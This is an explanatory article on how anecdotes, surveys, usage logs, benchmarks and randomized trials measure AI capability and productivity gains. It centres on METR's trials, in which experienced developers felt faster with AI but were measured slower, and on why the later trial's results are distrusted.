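# User anecdotes, benchmarks and trials as measures of AI capability

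## The kinds of evidence and what each can show

Users, companies and governments learn what artificial intelligence systems can do from stories, surveys, records of use, standardized tests and experiments. Most of these systems are language models such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, which answer written requests with text or computer code. Many now work as agents, carrying out a long series of steps on their own, such as editing files and running programs.

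Different kinds of evidence often conflict. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares two estimates of the longest task that current models complete 80% of the time, with length measured by the time a person would need. One estimate is based on standardized test scores, and the other on OpenAI's and Google's internal data on their own staff's use of AI. The test scores implied tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's data did, and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are unreliable because Naam had to convert a general index of scores into task lengths, but the conversion would have to be very wrong to explain a gap of that size.

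### Five kinds of evidence

An anecdote is one person's account of what an AI system did for them, given without a count of the other attempts. For example, in *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, a post in the AI newsletter One Useful Thing, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick shared an impressive clip from OpenAI's video generator Sora 2. He had asked for documentary footage of a 1960s band's last concert before an "incident with the swarm of otters". Readers learn that Sora 2 can make such a clip, but not whether Mollick discarded any others first.

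A self-report is a user's own estimate, usually in a survey, of how much AI helped. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools. In its May 2026 post on the survey, METR also compared the strengths and weaknesses of surveys, benchmarks, trials and usage data. Surveys are cheap and broad, AI companies can easily run them on their own staff, and they can address some questions that no other method can. METR considers their worst fault to be that people have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately. To say how much faster AI has made you, for example, you must estimate how long last month's work would have taken without it.

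A usage log is a record that software makes automatically as people use an AI tool, such as transcripts, sessions or code changes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presents data on how the company's own researchers use agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They managed 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Logs can also be used to estimate time saved. METR (2026) used 5,305 transcripts from seven of its staff to calculate a time savings factor, the estimated time for a task without AI divided by the time spent on it with AI. METR lists size, low cost and range of tasks as advantages of such data, and selection effects and difficulty of interpretation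 as drawbacks, since people tend to use AI for tasks where they expect it to help.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, run the same way on every model. METR's best-known benchmark rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and reports a model's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Benchmarks are standardized and easy to replicate, and although they cost a lot to build, researchers can rerun them with changes at little cost. But according to METR, scores may overstate how well models do in ordinary work and are hard to translate into quantities people care about, and benchmark builders favor tasks that take little effort to grade.

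METR has tried to correct that last fault. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's suite. One new task was to design an evaluation of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. The same models kept improving exponentially on coding tasks that a program can check.

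A randomized trial is an experiment in which chance decides who, or which task, gets the AI tool. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly decided, for each of 246 real programming tasks, whether the developer could use AI. Because the two groups of tasks differ only by luck and by the tool, a large difference in the time they take must come from the tool. METR rates trials as carefully controlled, with results that may hold well outside the experiment. Trials are also very expensive, and they may become more so, because somebody has to do the comparison work without AI, which gets more expensive as the tools improve. Drawing on a biology trial, METR (2026) warns that test conditions may also lead researchers to underestimate what a model can do in the real world.

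### Whether, how often, and how much it helps

METR left anecdotes out of its comparison. The value of anecdotes depends on the question, and arguments about AI tend to mix up three questions: whether a system can do a task at all, how often it succeeds, and how much it helps a person.

Capability is what an AI system can do under stated conditions, as distinct from how often it does so in ordinary use. The conditions matter because the same model performs differently in different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that sets its instructions, memory, tools and reasoning effort. Uplift is how much more a person achieves with AI than they would without it.

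A system with a low success rate can still be very useful. Suppose it solves a certain kind of mathematical problem once in 100 attempts, and a computer can check each answer. In 500 attempts, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one solution, and the 495 or so failures use up only computing time.

An AI system can have a high success rate on a task and still save its user no time. Suppose a task takes a person an hour by hand, while asking the AI and checking its answer takes half an hour. If the answer is bad, the person then has to do the task by hand. With a 90% success rate, the task takes 36 minutes on average (30, plus a tenth of 60). With a 50% success rate, it takes 60 minutes and the AI saves nothing. Now suppose an expert can do the task by hand in half an hour but needs just as long as anyone else to use the AI and check its work. Even at 90% success, the expert averages 33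 minutes with the AI, which is slower than working alone. The benchmark score is the same for both people, so only measuring the people themselves would show the difference in uplift.

### What posts reveal: an example with invented numbers

Few people write about what they did with an AI system, and those who succeeded are probably more likely to do so than those who failed. If 5% of the people who succeed at a task post about it and 0.5% of those who fail do, a success is ten times as likely to be posted about as a failure.

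| True success rate | Succeed | Fail | Posts about success | Posts about failure | Share of posts reporting success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 9,000 | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 8,000 | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| 80% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 10 | 98% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 450 | 5 | 99% |

If a success is ten times as likely as a failure to produce a post, the odds of success among posts are ten times the true odds. When a system works one time in ten, the true odds are 1 to 9 and the odds among posts are 10 to 9, as in the first row. A reader who takes the posts at face value will then think the system works about half the time. If a better model doubles the true success rate, the share of posts that report success rises from 53% to 71%. That share is too high in both cases, but it rises whenever the true rate does, as long as the factor stays at ten.

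The posts show the direction of a change much more reliably than its size. A real improvement of ten points moves them by 18 points at the bottom of the table and by one point at the top.

All of this assumes that posting habits stay the same, and they may not. If the true success rate doubles from 10% to 20%, but people find successes less newsworthy and only 2.5% of those who succeed now post, the share of happy posts rises only from 53% to 56%. If the success rate stays at 10% but frustrated users become three times as likely to complain, the share falls to 27% and the system appears to have got worse. Counting happy posts instead of measuring their share is riskier still, because ten times as many people using the same system will post ten times as many successes.

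### What one success, a run of failures and a score can prove

One success proves that the success rate is above zero, but nothing more about the rate. Even that requires somebody to have checked that the result is correct and that the system produced it without unreported help.

A large group of users is more likely than a careful tester to find a rare ability. If a system succeeds once in 1,000 tries, a tester who makes 100 attempts has roughly a 10% chance of seeing a success. If 10,000 users each try once, at least one success is practically certain. But if only one success in twenty leads to a public post, the chance of any post appearing is about 40%.

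Repeated failures show less than people often suppose, because they only put a likely upper limit on a system's success rate. If a system has failed n times in a row, its true success rate is probably below 3/n. With a true rate p, the chance of n straight failures is (1 − p)^n, which for large n falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A system with a higher rate would therefore have had more than a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. After a hundred failures, the rate is probably below about 3%, but after ten, the system could still plausibly succeed one time in four. The limit applies only to the conditions of the attempts, and a different harness or better instructions could give a different rate.

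A benchmark score has sampling error because its tasks are a sample of the similar tasks its builders could have chosen. The standard error, which is the typical size of this error, is the square root of p(1 − p)/N for a success rate p on N tasks. For a 50% score on 500 tasks, it is about 2 percentage points. Researchers usually report this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, most often 95%. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side, so here it runs from roughly 46% to 54%. A three-point lead of one model over another on such a test could easily be luck, unless a task-by-task comparison shows otherwise.

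Other benchmarks have far wider intervals. The 12-hour figure Cotra gave for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few very long tasks, the completion times for many of those were only guesses, and the model had solved nearly everything in it. Cotra declined to take the number literally, but it still showed that progress was ahead of Cotra's January 2026 forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year.

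### Consistent answers and true answers

Testing more tasks or surveying more people reduces sampling error but not other errors. The terms reliability and validity help distinguish the kinds of error. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer, and valid if it tracks what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but doesn't give your correct weight.

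METR's survey worded its question about the value of AI in several ways. Most answers agreed moderately well with one another, and METR removed only 3% of respondents for anomalies. METR admits that these checks test whether people's perceptions are consistent, and that there are few ways to test whether those perceptions match reality.

As with the posts in the invented example, errors in measuring time horizons can distort their level without much affecting the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons under several different treatments of the human completion times. The speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves moved by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error as large as the spread between people. Fithian (2026), in *On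 the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across 228 tasks and 26 systems, tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty climbed steadily beyond half an hour. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Selection bias is error that arises because the people, tasks or stories observed differ systematically from those not observed. It fully explains the posting example, and it affects more formal sources too. About 2% of the people METR emailed answered its survey, and METR suspects that people who had thought a lot about the topic, or who held unusual views on AI use, were more likely to finish it. Selection bias can also affect trials. A later METR experiment was hard to interpret because some developers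 did not want to work without AI, and METR (2026) hopes to reduce this problem with shorter experiments and possibly higher pay. Naam sees selection bias in benchmarks as well, because tasks that a program can grade leave out the messier parts of real work.

A novelty effect is a change in behavior or opinion that happens because a tool is new, and that fades or reverses with use. Enthusiasm in the first week can inflate ratings, and clumsiness with an unfamiliar tool can worsen results. Becker and colleagues looked for signs of clumsiness and found no clear learning effect over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, the AI code editor most of them used. This is some reassurance about the first weeks, but it doesn't show what a year of practice would do.

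Task substitution means doing tasks that were not worth doing until AI made them quicker. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and code changes. Each document or code change takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change but does not speed up documents. The engineer keeps the same split of hours, so they still produce four documents but now make eight code changes instead of four.

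The old day's work, four code changes and four documents, would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. The increase in the value of the work lies between these figures, depending on how well extra code changes substitute for extra documents. If AI speeds up coding fivefold, the range widens to 67% to 200%. METR uses the name "Cadillac task" for a low-value job that someone does only because AI has made it quick. Someone who spends an afternoon on an elaborate dashboard can truthfully report a thirtyfold speedup on it but have gained almost nothing.

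Becker and colleagues object to counts of output for a related reason. Lines of code and numbers of completed tasks may both rise without any gain in productivity, because AI can lengthen code without making it do more and developers can split one piece of work into several tasks.

### The case for practitioners' judgment

Mollick has argued that experienced users' impressions matter, despite the many sources of error in informal evidence. Benchmark questions and answers are often public and end up in training data, and nobody is sure what the questions measure. MMLU-Pro, a popular test of knowledge, includes one about the average skull capacity of *Homo erectus*. It is also unclear whether going from 84% to 85% is as hard as going from 40% to 41%. The few robust benchmarks cover mathematics, science, reasoning and coding, so they give almost no guidance to a buyer who cares about writing,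 business advice or empathy. People who work with many models, however, easily recognize differences that they may struggle to describe.

The argument is strongest when practitioners are systematic. Mollick asks every new image or video model for an otter on a plane, and the programmer Simon Willison asks every model to draw a pelican on a bike. In July 2024, in a passage that Willison reproduced, Mollick also recommended keeping an "impossibility list" of things that your experiments show AI cannot quite do, and retrying each one whenever a new model appears. Someone who keeps such a list records failures as well as successes, so the list is a small private benchmark rather than a collection of anecdotes. It covers work that matters to its owner and is unlikely to appear in any model's training data.

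Mollick's test of business advice revealed a difference between models that published benchmarks had missed. He described a dubious company that would deliver guacamole by drone and asked several models to rate its prospects ten times each on a scale of 1 to 10. Each model gave fairly similar ratings each time, but the models differed by three or four points. A firm that took advice from one of them thousands of times would be steered the same way every time.

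This sort of testing is common. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of "vibe-testing", surveyed mostly technical users and found that 82% of respondents had judged models by trying them on their own prompts. The most common methods were using tasks from their own work and side-by-side comparison.

Mollick concedes that models answer differently each time, that better prompts may change the result, and that the judge relies on feelings. He thinks this kind of test is enough for an individual choosing a tool, but that an organization should test models repeatedly on realistic tasks and have experts assess the answers. OpenAI did this in GDPval, a benchmark of professional work whose graders did not know which answers came from a machine.

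A person who tries 20 prompts and sees half succeed has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so private tests can reveal large differences between models but will miss small ones. Practitioners are also better placed to judge whether a model can do their work, or which of two models does it better, than to judge how much time it saves them. The developers in the early-2025 trial misjudged this by about 40 percentage points.

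### What counts as anticipating an outcome

A deployment outcome is what happened once a system was in ordinary use, such as work accepted, software released, time or money saved, or harm done. Evidence anticipated an outcome if it was on record before anyone knew the outcome and pointed to the right answer to the same question. A verified demonstration that a model can write a working program anticipates people releasing programs that the model wrote. It does not anticipate how many hours they save, and should not be credited or faulted for that. If two sources both had the direction right, the one whose figure was closer to the outcome anticipated it better. A prediction so loose that either result would have fitted it does not count.

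The outcome also has to be measured independently of the source under test, since a second survey of the same people's impressions cannot confirm the first, and the dates have to match. METR notes that surveys have tended to show larger productivity gains than field experiments, but also that most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys in 2025 or later, when the systems were much more capable. Some of the gap may therefore come from improvements in the models, not from errors in either source.

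## Experienced developers who felt faster and were measured slower

METR's early-2025 trial is the clearest case of a self-report that conflicts with a measurement, because the same developers provided both for the same tasks. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, including the machine learning library scikit-learn and a Haskell compiler. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

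### The experiment

Each developer listed work they already wanted to do on their project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split longer jobs into tasks of two hours or less where they could. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that task, so they could not save the easier tasks for one condition.

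The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available in February and March 2025, when most of the work took place. When AI was not allowed, they could use a search engine but no chatbot, agent or AI autocomplete. The researchers supplied Cursor subscriptions and gave each developer basic training in a half-hour call.

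The developers earned $150 an hour. A bonus for each finished task would have encouraged speed, but it might also have led them to split tasks or lower their standards. Hourly pay gave them no reason to hurry, but the rate was the same whether or not they could use AI, so it could distort the comparison only if they dawdled more with AI. Screen recordings show that they were idle for a somewhat larger share of the time when they could use AI, so this remains possible.

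The developers logged how long they worked on each task, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. These times are also self-reported, but they are a much simpler kind of self-report because the developers didn't have to guess how long the same work would have taken without AI. Recordings of some tasks provide a check on the logs. On those tasks, AI lengthened the work by 24% according to the logs and by 25% according to the length of the recordings.

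### Estimating the effect

No developer did the same task twice, so a simple comparison of average times would mix the effect of AI with differences in difficulty. Becker and colleagues used each developer's own estimate to separate the two. Their model is

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

where T is the time the task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is whatever the model leaves unexplained. The number of interest is β, and exp(β) − 1 converts it into a percentage change in time. Logarithms suit the problem because they turn ratios into differences. If AI makes every task take a fifth longer, it adds the same amount to the logarithm of a ten-minute task as to that of a four-hour one.

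Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Task | AI allowed | Forecast without AI (minutes) | Actual time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 60 | 60 |
| B | No | 100 | 100 |
| C | Yes | 80 | 96 |
| D | Yes | 120 | 144 |

The tasks with AI, C and D, took 120 minutes on average, 50% longer than the 80 minutes for the others, but the developer had expected them to take longer anyway. A and B took exactly as long as forecast, and C and D each took 20% longer than forecast. The model fits these four tasks perfectly with α = 0, δ = 1 and β = log 1.2, or about 0.18, which gives a slowdown of 20%.

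In the trial, tasks took 34% longer on average with AI before any adjustment. By chance, the coin toss had assigned slightly longer tasks to AI. Developers had forecast that these would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the rest. After adjustment for the forecasts, the slowdown was 19%. The adjustment did not require accurate forecasts. Developers made them before the coin toss, so its result could not influence them, and their correlation of about 0.6 with actual times was high enough to reduce the noise.

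### What people expected and what happened

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI. The table shows how long it would take with AI, according to each group and the trial.

| Source | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | 61 |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | 62 |
| The developers, forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| The developers, belief after the study | 80 |
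| Measured | 119 (95% interval 102 to 139) |

The experts' forecasts were less accurate than the developers', even though the experts had detailed information about the study's design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI, and most could earn up to $50 for an accurate forecast. After months of work, the developers had lowered their estimate of the time saved only from 24% to 20%.

The developers were better at ranking tasks by how much AI would help than at judging its overall effect. The more time a developer expected AI to save on a task, the smaller the slowdown was. On tasks where they expected to save a third of their time or more, AI did not slow them down, but they did not get the saving they expected either.

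### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and nothing conclusive on the other ten. Much of this evidence comes from small subgroups and interviews, and they describe it as speculative.

The developers knew their code extremely well, so AI had little to add. Before each task, they rated how much similar work they had done and whether they could do the task from memory. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best, and AI was more useful on unfamiliar ones. One developer, using a feature of the version control system Git for the first time, thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI.

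The projects were also large and old, and much of the knowledge needed to change them was not written down. One developer said it is very hard to convey to a model that a certain line has to stay because of an odd compatibility issue with older data. Others said agents edited unrelated parts of the code.

Unreliable output also slowed developers down. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three-quarters of them read every line of AI code, and 56% often had to make major changes to it. On tasks with AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting everything and doing it by hand. These developers were in the same position as the expert in the earlier invented example, who needs as long as anyone else to check AI work but gains less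 from it.

The fifth cause is that the developers misjudged how AI affected their speed. They didn't have to use it, so if they had noticed that it was costing them time, they could have stopped, and the slowdown should have shrunk toward zero. They kept using it because they believed it was saving them time.

Unfamiliar editors, abandoned tasks and forbidden AI use do not explain the slowdown. Developers who used similar editors in both conditions were 24% slower with AI, those who completed every task assigned to them were 21% slower, and labelers found forbidden AI use in only three of 54 recordings.

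It is less clear whether developers did more work when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.16), and the extra code may just be wordier. Developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if larger tasks explained the slowdown. If the AI-assisted work was more thorough in ways that nobody measured, the 19% slowdown overstates the loss in productivity.

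### Why they did not notice

Quentin Anthony, who worked on GPT-NeoX, software for training language models, during the trial, had been telling the researchers how much AI was helping him. In an interview with the newsletter Engineering Enablement, he said he found the average slowdown "totally unexpected" when he read the draft paper. He thinks people overestimate the benefit because working with AI is fun, so when a model finally fixes a bug, they remember the pleasant back-and-forth and forget how long it took.

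Anthony described two habits that make this worse. People find it so satisfying when a model writes documentation or tests in ten seconds that they try the same approach on tasks that suit it less. And after spending half an hour trying to get a usable answer, they are reluctant to give up, so they spend another half hour. He suggests setting a limit, perhaps ten minutes, and then writing the code by hand.

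The podcast host Patrick McKenzie, in *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, pointed to "flow", a state of deep concentration in which programmers lose track of time. Flow would explain errors in their time estimates, but not why the errors favored AI, unless programmers reach flow more often with AI. Anthony's explanation predicts errors in that direction. It also fits the finding of Becker and colleagues that 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the study. Some had said that AI made the work less effortful, and a person may reasonably prefer an easier hour to a harder 50 minutes. Their mistake would then be to describe easier work as faster.

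The developers recorded all their own times, but no single developer's records contained enough information to correct their belief, even if they remembered every task perfectly. The width of the published interval implies that the time a task took typically differed from the model's prediction by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction. A developer with 15 tasks, about half of them done with AI, could therefore easily get an estimate of AI's effect that was wrong by a factor of almost two. A real slowdown of 19% could look like anything from a saving of 36% to a doubling of the time.

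*AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that Anthony cut his own completion time by 38% with AI and was one of four participants who were faster with it. He completed only ten tasks, five in each condition, so the same arithmetic gives a range from roughly 71% less time to 33% more. Even if AI had slowed all 16 developers by exactly 19%, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one of them showed a saving as large as his. He may well have been faster, since he trains AI models for a living and adopted coding assistants early, but neither his impression nor his ten tasks can establish it.

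### How well the result stands up

The trial had only 16 developers, but the coin toss assigned tasks rather than people, so each developer served as their own comparison and the result does not depend on the 16 being alike. The small sample does matter for conclusions about other developers, and for the slowdown itself, because the interval begins at only 2%. METR (2025) has said that the evidence for the developers' misjudgment is stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. It considered a headline about overestimated speedups before deciding that the slowdown was a real measured effect that it should report plainly. That ranking is reasonable because a true slowdown close to zero would be only just outside the interval, while the developers' belief in a 20% saving is about five standard errors from the measurement.

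The study may also have underrepresented programmers who depend heavily on AI, since they might refuse to give it up for half their tasks. Nobody raised this objection during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that it would put them off a future study. By late 2025, this reluctance was common enough to distort METR's follow-up experiment.

Critics who say that the developers knew their code too well for AI to help are largely repeating one of the paper's own findings. Becker and colleagues contrast their trial with an experiment by Peng and colleagues, in which developers with AI built a very basic web server 56% faster. Programs like that are probably common in the models' training data, and writing one doesn't require years of experience with a project. Becker and colleagues consider their result compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The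 developers' familiarity with their code therefore limits how far the slowdown applies, but it does not explain why they misjudged their own speed.

Willison suspected that the developers lacked practice. More than half had never used Cursor, and he thought AI tools might take much longer to master than people expect, so that newcomers lose time while they learn. Nate Rush, a co-author of the paper, replied that developers in earlier studies had similar or less experience with their tools and were still faster. Over 90% of the participants had experience prompting language models, the skill most outside reviewers had thought important before they knew the result. The forecasters also knew how experienced the developers were and still expected large time savings.

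Rush conceded that some skills may emerge only after hundreds of hours, which the trial could not test. But he also pointed out that heavy users may get worse at programming without AI, so a trial on them could show a large speedup partly because their unassisted work had slowed down. The paper also reports that excluding up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI made little difference to the slowdown. Like the flat results over the first 30 to 50 hours, this is evidence against a short learning curve.

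Willison also pointed out that the one developer who reported more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI, by an estimated 25% or so. After publication, a second developer told the researchers that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed this developer down, and including both in the estimate reduces the speedup to roughly zero. Practice may still help, but the trial is no longer evidence that it does. After reading Rush's reply, Willison gave most weight to the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects.

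### Whether the gap is general

One trial cannot show that people usually overestimate how much AI helps them. Joel Becker told McKenzie that he would call self-reports "unreliable" but was not sure that they were systematically too optimistic. Other studies can show whether people's impressions tend to differ from measurements in the same direction.

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviews 45 papers on AI coding assistants. It extracts 167 results from the 27 that deal explicitly with productivity and classifies each as positive, negative, neutral or mixed.

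| Type of measure | Results | Positive | Negative | Neutral or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived, such as survey answers | 90 | 64 (71%) | 6 (7%) | 20 (22%) |
| Objective, such as recorded times | 77 | 42 (55%) | 11 (14%) | 24 (31%) |

Perceived measures were positive more often, by about 17 percentage points. A 95% interval for that difference would run from about 2 to 31 points if all 167 results were independent, but many papers contributed several results, so the true uncertainty is larger. Wittig and colleagues present their statistical test as exploratory. The review also counts only the direction of each result, so a saving of 2% counts the same as one of 50%. Unlike in METR's trial, the two rows mostly come from different people doing different work.

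Some of the difference may come from how researchers word their questions. In many surveys, people agree or disagree with a statement such as "My productivity is improved using the AI tool". Someone who disagrees may mean that the tool made no difference or that it slowed them down, so these surveys often can't record a slowdown. This doesn't explain the gap in METR's trial, where developers were told in the exit survey to enter 2 if AI had made them twice as fast and 0.5 if it had made them twice as slow. Their answers still averaged a 20% time saving.

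Errors in the objective measures could have the opposite effect. These measures include counts of lines of code and proposed changes, the kind of measure that Becker and colleagues object to, so some of the 42 positive objective results may be too favorable. Overall, the review makes it more likely that developers' perceptions tend to be optimistic, but it doesn't show by how much. Subtracting 40 points from every developer's estimate would be a mistake, because that was the error in only one trial.

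*Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,989 engineers at the bank BNY Mellon about the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Some 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with it, while about 60% thought it saved them less than an hour a week. These results are sometimes read as evidence of the same gap between felt and measured speed, but both figures are self-reports. Nobody measured the time saved, and the company had no reliable objective data for all of its engineers. The time question also had no option for people who thought Copilot had slowed them down.

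The survey does show that satisfaction is a poor measure of time saved, even when users estimate the time themselves. The correlation between the two answers was 0.34, so one accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied although they reported saving no more than half an hour a week, and over 100 reported saving more than two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied. In interviews, Chen and colleagues heard about benefits that have little to do with speed, such as not having to interrupt coworkers with questions.

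The METR trial measured how long real tasks took, including the changes reviewers asked for, and the other evidence should be judged against that outcome. The trial itself cannot be credited with predicting it. Benchmarks gave no figure for time saved, but their results seemed consistent with a speedup. METR had recently found that AI systems could complete software tasks that take people one to two hours, about the size of those in the trial, although maintainers may reject code that passes automatic tests. The developers' forecast was 43 points from the measured result, and the experts' forecasts were 57 and 58 points away. The developers' estimate after the study was closest, at 39 points away, but like the forecasts it was wrong about whether AI saved time.

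## The trial that developers would not join

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment to find out whether newer AI tools had changed the 19% slowdown it had measured early that year. It used largely the same method, randomly deciding for each task whether the developer could use AI. METR published the results in February 2026 but warned readers not to rely on them. Many developers had not wanted to work without AI, and some had refused to take part for that reason.

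### The results

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained the problem in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The new experiment covered 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and 143 code repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller, newer and less mature ones.

| Group | Time with AI compared with time without | 95% interval |
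|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group. The evidence that something changed between the two trials is stronger. On the logarithmic scale that METR uses, the returning developers' result is about 1.4 standard errors from zero but about 2.3 from the first trial's result. This calculation treats the two estimates as independent and does not account for the six original developers who did not return.

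The new recruits' small time saving is surprising. If AI slowed developers down in early 2025 partly because their projects were large and old, it should have helped more on small, new ones. But the gap between the two groups is only about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

A different result also doesn't prove that the tools improved. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how much results might vary if researchers repeated the first trial under other conditions. One trial can't show this, so the analysis uses the typical variation in collections of medical and economic trials. Based on the economic trials, the average effect of early-2025 AI could lie between 55% less time and 193% more. Based on the medical trials and a further assumption about the average, the range narrows to between 29% less and 70% more. Ten developers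 took part in both METR trials, which removes one source of variation, but the pay, tools and mix of projects changed.

### Why METR distrusts them

METR's (2026) main concern is the developers who declined to take part. During 2025, more open-source developers adopted agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and more of them said they would not want to do half their work without AI. One participant in the first trial felt "torn" about joining the second because they wanted to help update the data but liked AI too much to give it up. Developers with the highest expectations of AI were the most likely to refuse, so the trial probably missed many of the people AI helps most.

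Developers who did join could still choose which tasks to submit. When METR asked, 30% to 50% said they had held some back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One compared programming without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Another said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse. Suppose a developer expects a task to take two hours with AI and 20 without. If they are randomly assigned to work without AI, the study pays them $2,700 for the 18 extra hours at the old rate and $900 at the new one. Someone who values their time at $100 an hour would accept that risk in the first trial but not in the second. Based on interviews and surveys, METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the refusals. The experiment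 cannot separate the two causes because the tools improved and the pay fell at the same time.

Measuring time became harder too, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, does other work for 40 minutes, and then spends 10 minutes checking the agent's work. The task would have taken 40 minutes by hand. AI appears to have halved the time if the developer logs only their own 20 minutes, but to have made the task 50% longer if they log the whole hour.

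Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. People probably tend to abandon the tasks that go badly. If four tasks without AI would take 2, 2, 2 and 6 hours, their average is 3 hours, but it falls to 2 if the developer abandons the longest. If similar tasks take 2 hours with AI, the trial will show no saving, although the true saving is a third. Adjusting for forecasts does not help if the developer expected all four tasks to take 2 hours.

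Other problems could make AI look better than it is. Some developers said they attempted different tasks with agents, ones that suited AI, so the time they saved may exceed the gain in value. Others said the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions. The trial overstated the benefit if the work done with AI was worse, but understated it if that work had more tests and documentation.

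METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true effect for these developers, and that AI probably helped them more in early 2026 than a year earlier. But it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the new data suggest recent models "cause material acceleration". Neither interval alone supports that claim, so it depends on METR being right about which developers and tasks are missing.

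### How missing tasks hide a saving

An example with invented numbers shows how large the bias could be. A developer has ten tasks, each of which would take ten hours by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. The developer submits all of the first seven but may hold back some of the last three.

| High-saving tasks submitted | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Saving in the trial |
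|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 72.5 | 27.5% |
| 2 | 90 | 70.5 | 21.7% |
| 1 | 80 | 68.5 | 14.4% |
| 0 | 70 | 66.5 | 5% |

The saving is 27.5% across all ten tasks, but if the developer holds back the three tasks with the largest savings, the measured saving is 5%. Recruiting more developers like this one makes that estimate more precise but no closer to 27.5%.

METR's statistical model would show an even larger gap. It averages the proportional change on each task instead of adding up hours, so a few very large savings count for more. It would give a saving of about 40% for all ten tasks and still 5% for the seven ordinary ones.

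This example assumes that developers know which tasks AI will speed up. If AI would also have saved only 5% on the three tasks they held back, the trial would have had no bias. Developers' refusals show what they believe, and in early 2025, their beliefs about AI's overall effect were wrong. Someone may also refuse to work without AI just because it makes the work more pleasant.

However, the developers in the first trial had some idea of which tasks AI would help with most, although they were too optimistic about all of them. If that was still true in late 2025, AI would probably have saved more time on the missing tasks than on the rest.

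### An independent look at the data

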